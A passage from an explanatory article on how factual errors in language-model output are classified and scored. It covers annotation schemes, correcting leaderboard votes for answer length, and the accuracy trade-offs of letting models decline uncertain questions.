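| "The temperature is below 25 degrees" | No | No | Independent |
| "The temperature is below 22 degrees" | No | No | Contradictory |

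Two further categories cover outputs that are faulty whatever the source contains. One is for empty truths, such as "x is Italian or not", and the other is for self-contradictions, such as "x is a veggie steak restaurant".

Earlier schemes merged some of these categories. One recorded only whether a text added or omitted information, so it did not distinguish the last two rows of the table. Another separated contradictions from unsupported additions but left out omissions. The difference between an output that is too strong and one that contradicts its source matters to readers because the first may still be true, while the second can't be if the source is correct.

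All five weather sentences are equally fluent, so fluency can't affect how the scheme classifies them. But the scheme doesn't measure how serious an error is or how much a text leaves out. It also requires careful readers, since someone who took "wall-to-wall sunshine" literally would wrongly mark the walls as an invented detail.

It also works best when a program has to express everything in its source. A summary should follow from its source, but it leaves things out on purpose. A chatbot answering a general question usually has no source. Van Deemter suggests asking instead whether the answer is true and whether it is informative enough, which again requires checking facts.

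#### Expert annotation

Craig Thomson and Ehud Reiter proposed a more practical scheme in 2020. As van Deemter describes it, annotators mark each problem as a wrong number, a wrong name, a wrong word, a misleading use of context, a claim they can't check, or something else. Style should influence them less, because they have to look up a number to decide whether it is wrong. Reiter says that more researchers now ask knowledgeable people to mark specific problems this way instead of giving ratings.

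The scheme has gaps too. On van Deemter's reading, it has no category for a plain omission, and all four faulty weather sentences would count as wrong numbers, including "above 21 degrees", which is true.

Even careful annotators can agree and still be wrong. In Sadi and colleagues' study, two of the researchers scored the answers, and they agreed about correctness 92.5 percent of the time on a sample both had scored. But both had been marking many replies that only asked for the missing detail as incorrect. Under their own rules, these counted as declining to answer. The team had to change 247 labels. Otherwise, models would have lost points for asking a sensible question.

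### Correcting votes for style

Public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes could adjust statistically for style. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a response one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60 percent of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If a model wins 65 percent of its votes with answers that much longer, dividing its odds by 1.5 suggests that it would win about 55 percent at equal length. By the same adjustment, a model that won 60 percent would win only half.

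The correction could go too far, because a longer answer may contain more useful facts and so be better. It also covers only features that someone has measured, such as length and formatting, and a confident tone is harder to measure. Most importantly, if voters didn't notice that an answer was false, adjusting their votes for length or formatting won't reveal it.

### Giving credit for declining

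The last remedy changes the reward for guessing. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple check on four models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and declined to give a final answer if it judged the two inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the scores in the paper.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
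| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. But it also removed some right answers, so all four models scored lower on plain accuracy. When each wrong answer lost a point, all four scored higher with the check than without it. For Gemini, the check removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per hundred questions, so it is worth using if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. For the other three models, it is worth using even if wrong answers do less harm than that.

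Kalai and colleagues also tried the check with the scoring stated in the question, and it helped at every penalty. It helped even at zero because they used it there to pick the better of two answers instead of declining. Outside a test, though, people using a chatbot rarely state how bad a mistake would be for them.

Declining to answer also helps only if a system declines the right questions. In the 2023 study of four search engines, NeevaAI gave no answer to 22.7 percent of the questions, while the other three answered nearly all of them. Liu and colleagues found that declining more often did not go with better citations, though they had thought it might.

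### What developers and governments ask for

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, report that the company's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Writing quality isn't part of the ranking, so a well-written wrong answer still comes last. This fits van Deemter's view that veracity comes first.

However, they call the ranking vague. It leaves out how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so it doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it answers.

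Governments have begun to set safety standards for AI systems, and Reiter thinks this may lead them to take a formal role in deciding how to evaluate AI. A safety standard is narrower than a general duty to tell the truth. It could forbid chatbots from giving dangerous medical advice without covering a wrong date for Santa Anna. For the errors it did cover, it would work like the minimum level of veracity that van Deemter's argument supports, and developers could still decide how polished to make the writing.
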